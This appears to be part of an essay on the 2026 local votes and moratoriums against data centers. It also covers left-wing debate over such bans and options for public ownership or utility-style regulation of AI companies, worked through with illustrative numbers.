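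On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Only 31 of the 46 rejected particular projects or banned or paused construction, and 14 of those 31 affected only data centers above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts. Another ten were advisory. Four set general procedures, such as a public vote on large developments, and one required a hyperscale developer that wanted a tax break to post a bond first.

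The one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, isn't good evidence of support for data centers either. About 430 people voted, and three-quarters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot question didn't mention data centers.

Most of the results were lopsided. Opponents of data centers won 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes, though the average measure drew only about 5,500 voters. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the council's rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. But places with strong opposition are the most likely to hold such votes, so the results don't show how other towns would vote.

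The issue's effect on the congressional elections is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, only 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue. The pollster, TrueDot, also randomly split its sample to test the wording of another question. When it asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent reported any influence. Lundry concludes that people voted mainly on the cost of living, and that a data center was one part of it they could vote against directly.

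### How many places have banned data centers

Published counts of the bans seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different things. Robinson's figure of over 100 moratoriums as of June includes proposals at every level of government, many of which had not passed. Aaron Regunberg, a former Rhode Island legislator, wrote in Jacobin in April that dozens of cities, towns and counties had enacted moratoriums. Legislatures in at least a dozen states had considered them, but none had become law by the time Hochul signed her order.

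The November counts also differ. Mesa reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 measures and 40 wins for restriction or opposition. Lundry's count of 47 comes from Redbud Consulting's tracker *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes general voting rules if their supporters wrote them to stop a data center. This may explain the additional six. The difference hardly matters, because Harwood is the only exception in both counts.

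The bans are harder to classify. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, while Lundry counts only four blanket bans nationwide. Lundry probably counted some of the Ohio measures as bans with a size limit. Adding the November votes to earlier totals would also count some places twice, such as Alhambra, California, which already had a ban that its voters made harder to repeal.

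### The socialist dispute over moratoriums

Socialists disagree about these bans. In *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in Jacobin in April, the academic Holly Buck calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. She thinks it would probably increase the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. She wants democratic control over how AI develops instead.

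A ban on construction could protect companies that already own data centers. The Sanders bill would stop Amazon and Microsoft from building more, but it would also stop smaller competitors, and the two companies would keep the data centers they have. If demand for computing grew during the ban, they could raise prices without worrying about new rivals. A bank could pay those prices for AI, while a public school might have to go without it.

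Regunberg considers a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control over AI. Astra Taylor and the organizer Saul Levin agree with him. In *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech* (The Guardian, May 2026), they argue that data centers give people a physical place to confront an industry that is otherwise hard to reach. They also say Buck doesn't explain how ordinary people could win democratic control without this kind of pressure.

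Taylor and Levin also accuse Buck of portraying the movement as an elitist "dead end" that would only deny AI to poor people. That portrayal is harsher than the case she makes at the start of her article, where she criticizes the effects of moratoriums and says their supporters use familiar NIMBY ("not in my backyard") politics, a label for opposition to local development. She raises "serious equity concerns", but that doesn't amount to calling the supporters elitist, since a policy can hurt poor people even if its supporters are poor. Still, NIMBY often implies comfortable homeowners protecting their property, so it is easy to see why Taylor and Levin took offense. They also compare her argument to one by two Palantir executives, but the similarity doesn't make it wrong.

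The two sides share a goal and disagree mainly about bargaining power. Suppose a new data center would earn a company $200 million a year for ten years, and a proposed law would cost the company $30 million a year, or $300 million in all. If each year of delay costs it $200 million, the company would rather wait out a one-year pause than accept the law, but it would accept the law to avoid a pause of more than 18 months. If it can build in the next state for an extra $20 million, it has little reason to accept either.

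Leverage therefore depends on a pause that is hard to escape and has no known end date. The Sanders bill has both features, but most local bans are easy to escape. A local government can still use a ban to win concessions if the company badly wants a particular site, perhaps for its rare grid connection.

Texas provides some evidence for Taylor and Levin. Earlier in 2026, state regulators asked 377 companies about their data centers' use of water and power, and only 28 responded. After Abbott stopped grid approvals, the grid operator asked for information on 465 large projects and received it for 433. Although the two requests differed in their questions and in whom they covered, the threat of losing a grid connection is the most likely reason for the jump. But answering questions is much easier for a company than obeying new rules, so this is a modest test of how much leverage a pause provides.

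The leverage is also useful only if the campaigners will accept a deal. Those who want better rules for AI could let construction restart once Congress passed them, but that wouldn't satisfy someone trying to save a view of open fields. Taylor and Levin reply that the campaigners agree on many issues, including bills, water and unchecked corporate power. They also warn politicians not to ignore the issue, noting that Mills suspended her US Senate campaign days after her veto, though they don't establish that the veto was the reason.

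The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders worry that a focus on data center buildings hides how AI concentrates wealth and power. A company could settle every local complaint by using less water, moving its fans and paying for its own power lines, and still control the models, the data and the profits. Unlike a town's ban to protect its water supply, the Senate bill partly addresses this worry, because its conditions cover AI products and the distribution of wealth as well as the buildings.

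### A public stake in AI companies

Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. Robinson reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked to discuss the proposal with Sanders and that the two met in early June. Altman agreed that the public should participate in some way but opposed the 50 percent threshold, which Robinson says would deprive the companies of controlling shares.

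How much control a public stake gives the government depends on its voting rights. If every share has one vote, a government with exactly half the shares can block any decision but can't make one alone. If the public's shares carry no votes, the private owners keep control however large the government's stake is.

The government would also need a way to acquire the shares. At the $965 billion valuation that investors gave Anthropic, half the company would be worth about $480 billion. If the government paid that much, the present owners would exchange half the company for cash, which in Robinson's theory they would then need to invest elsewhere. A law could instead require the company to give the public enough new shares to own half of it. A fund that held 10 percent of the company would then hold 5 percent, and its stake would lose half its value. Owners would probably sue over such a law,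 because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

Robinson's point is that a public stake can either subsidize capital or constrain it. Suppose a company needs $10 billion to build data centers, and the government and private investors each provide $5 billion.

In the first arrangement, the public's shares have no votes. Private investors receive the first $800 million of each year's profit, and the government absorbs the first $5 billion of any losses. The company earns $1 billion a year, so the public gets $200 million. If the company fails and sells everything for $6 billion, the private investors get their $5 billion back and the public gets $1 billion.

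In the second arrangement, the government has half the votes, and the two sides share profits and losses equally. The government's directors refuse to approve the budget until the company agrees to charge public hospitals less, which reduces the annual profit to $800 million.

| | Public stake as subsidy | Public stake as constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of the investment | $5 billion of $10 billion | $5 billion of $10 billion |
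| Public votes | None | Half |
| Yearly profit to private investors | $800 million | $400 million |
| Yearly profit to the public | $200 million | $400 million |
| Private loss if the company fails | Nothing | $2 billion |
| Public loss if the company fails | $4 billion | $2 billion |

Politicians could describe both as 50 percent public ownership. A campaign that demands only a percentage could therefore succeed and still leave private owners better off than if they had put up all the money themselves.

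Votes don't guarantee that workers benefit, either. Officials could use them to demand more weapons work instead of cheaper software for hospitals. A government that takes half of a company's profit also has a reason to protect that profit. If a new safety law would cost the invented company $100 million a year, the public treasury would lose $50 million a year. Robinson recognizes part of this problem when he says the outcome depends on "how mounting class and popular struggles play out". That is reasonable, but it leaves open which voting rights or financial terms people in those struggles should ask for.

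### The shares the government already owns

Robinson thinks the emerging order needs some form of state capitalism, in which the state owns or steers companies that still operate for profit. As evidence, he writes that in early 2026 the US government committed an initial $10 billion to buying shares in companies such as Intel, the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and the missile business of L3Harris. However, the Intel and MP Materials deals date from 2025.

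The Intel deal gives the government weak voting rights, as in the first arrangement. The government acquired about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, took no seat on the board, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The money came from federal awards that Intel had won but not yet received, and that it had expected to keep without giving up any ownership. The deal still supported a private company, but on better terms for taxpayers than the subsidy it replaced.

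The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials and guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main rare earth product for ten years. If the market price falls below that level, the public pays the difference, which protects the private shareholders from one of their biggest risks, much as in the first arrangement. The government accepted the risk because it wanted a supplier outside China.

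Neither deal comes close to public ownership of AI. None of the four companies Robinson names is a leading AI developer, and $10 billion is about 1.4 percent of what the largest US technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Robinson cites a White House order that requires defense contractors to prove that they put military readiness first. He presents it as part of the state's support for the war economy, but it also limits what the contractors' owners can do. He closes with a choice between a state that strengthens capital and one that makes it accountable to workers, which leaves out a state that restrains owners for its own military purposes. Bello's account of governments pursuing AI for security fits that case better.

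### Public power and utility regulation

Governments could also leave AI companies in private hands and control what those companies depend on, such as electricity. About one in seven Americans already has public power, meaning that a city, state or other public body owns their electric utility. Most others buy electricity from private utilities whose prices the state regulates, and some people want governments to regulate large AI companies the same way.

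A simple formula gives the revenue that regulators allow a private utility:

*R* = *C* + *rK*

Here *R* is the utility's yearly revenue, *C* its operating costs, *K* its invested capital and *r* the permitted rate of return. A utility with $2 billion of costs, $10 billion of capital and a permitted return of 8 percent can collect $2.8 billion a year. A public utility has no shareholders to pay, so if it borrowed the $10 billion at 4 percent, it would need only $2.4 billion a year, not counting repayment of the principal. But its customers or taxpayers would bear almost the whole loss if it built a power plant for a data center that then closed. Regulators can make a private utility's shareholders bear some of that loss, though they often don't.

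Public ownership hasn't kept data centers out. xAI built Colossus in Memphis, where the city owns the electric utility, which buys power from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. Both agreed to supply the company, and neither stopped it from running its own gas turbines. Public ownership also hasn't clearly led to better prices in states with many data centers. Prices fell as demand grew in several states, including Nebraska, where public bodies and cooperatives supply all the electricity, and New Mexico, where most customers have private utilities.

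Regulating AI companies as utilities would more directly address the dependence Robinson describes. A regulator could require a company to serve all customers on equal terms and limit its prices. The supplier of the hospital's transcription software could then no longer raise its price just because switching would be expensive.

The formula has a serious weakness, however, because it rewards companies for building too much. If regulators allow a return of 8 percent on everything a company builds, another $1 billion data center that customers don't need still adds $80 million to its permitted yearly profit. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962, and regulators have struggled with it in the electricity industry ever since. If Robinson is right that investors have more capital than they can profitably use, they would want a guaranteed return on data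 centers. Regulators would have to approve each large investment as well as the prices, in an industry that changes much faster than electricity.

Neither remedy controls how employers use AI. A hospital could buy AI at a regulated price, from a data center that runs on public power, and still use it to replace its typists. To prevent that, the typists would need a union contract or a law that applies to the hospital.
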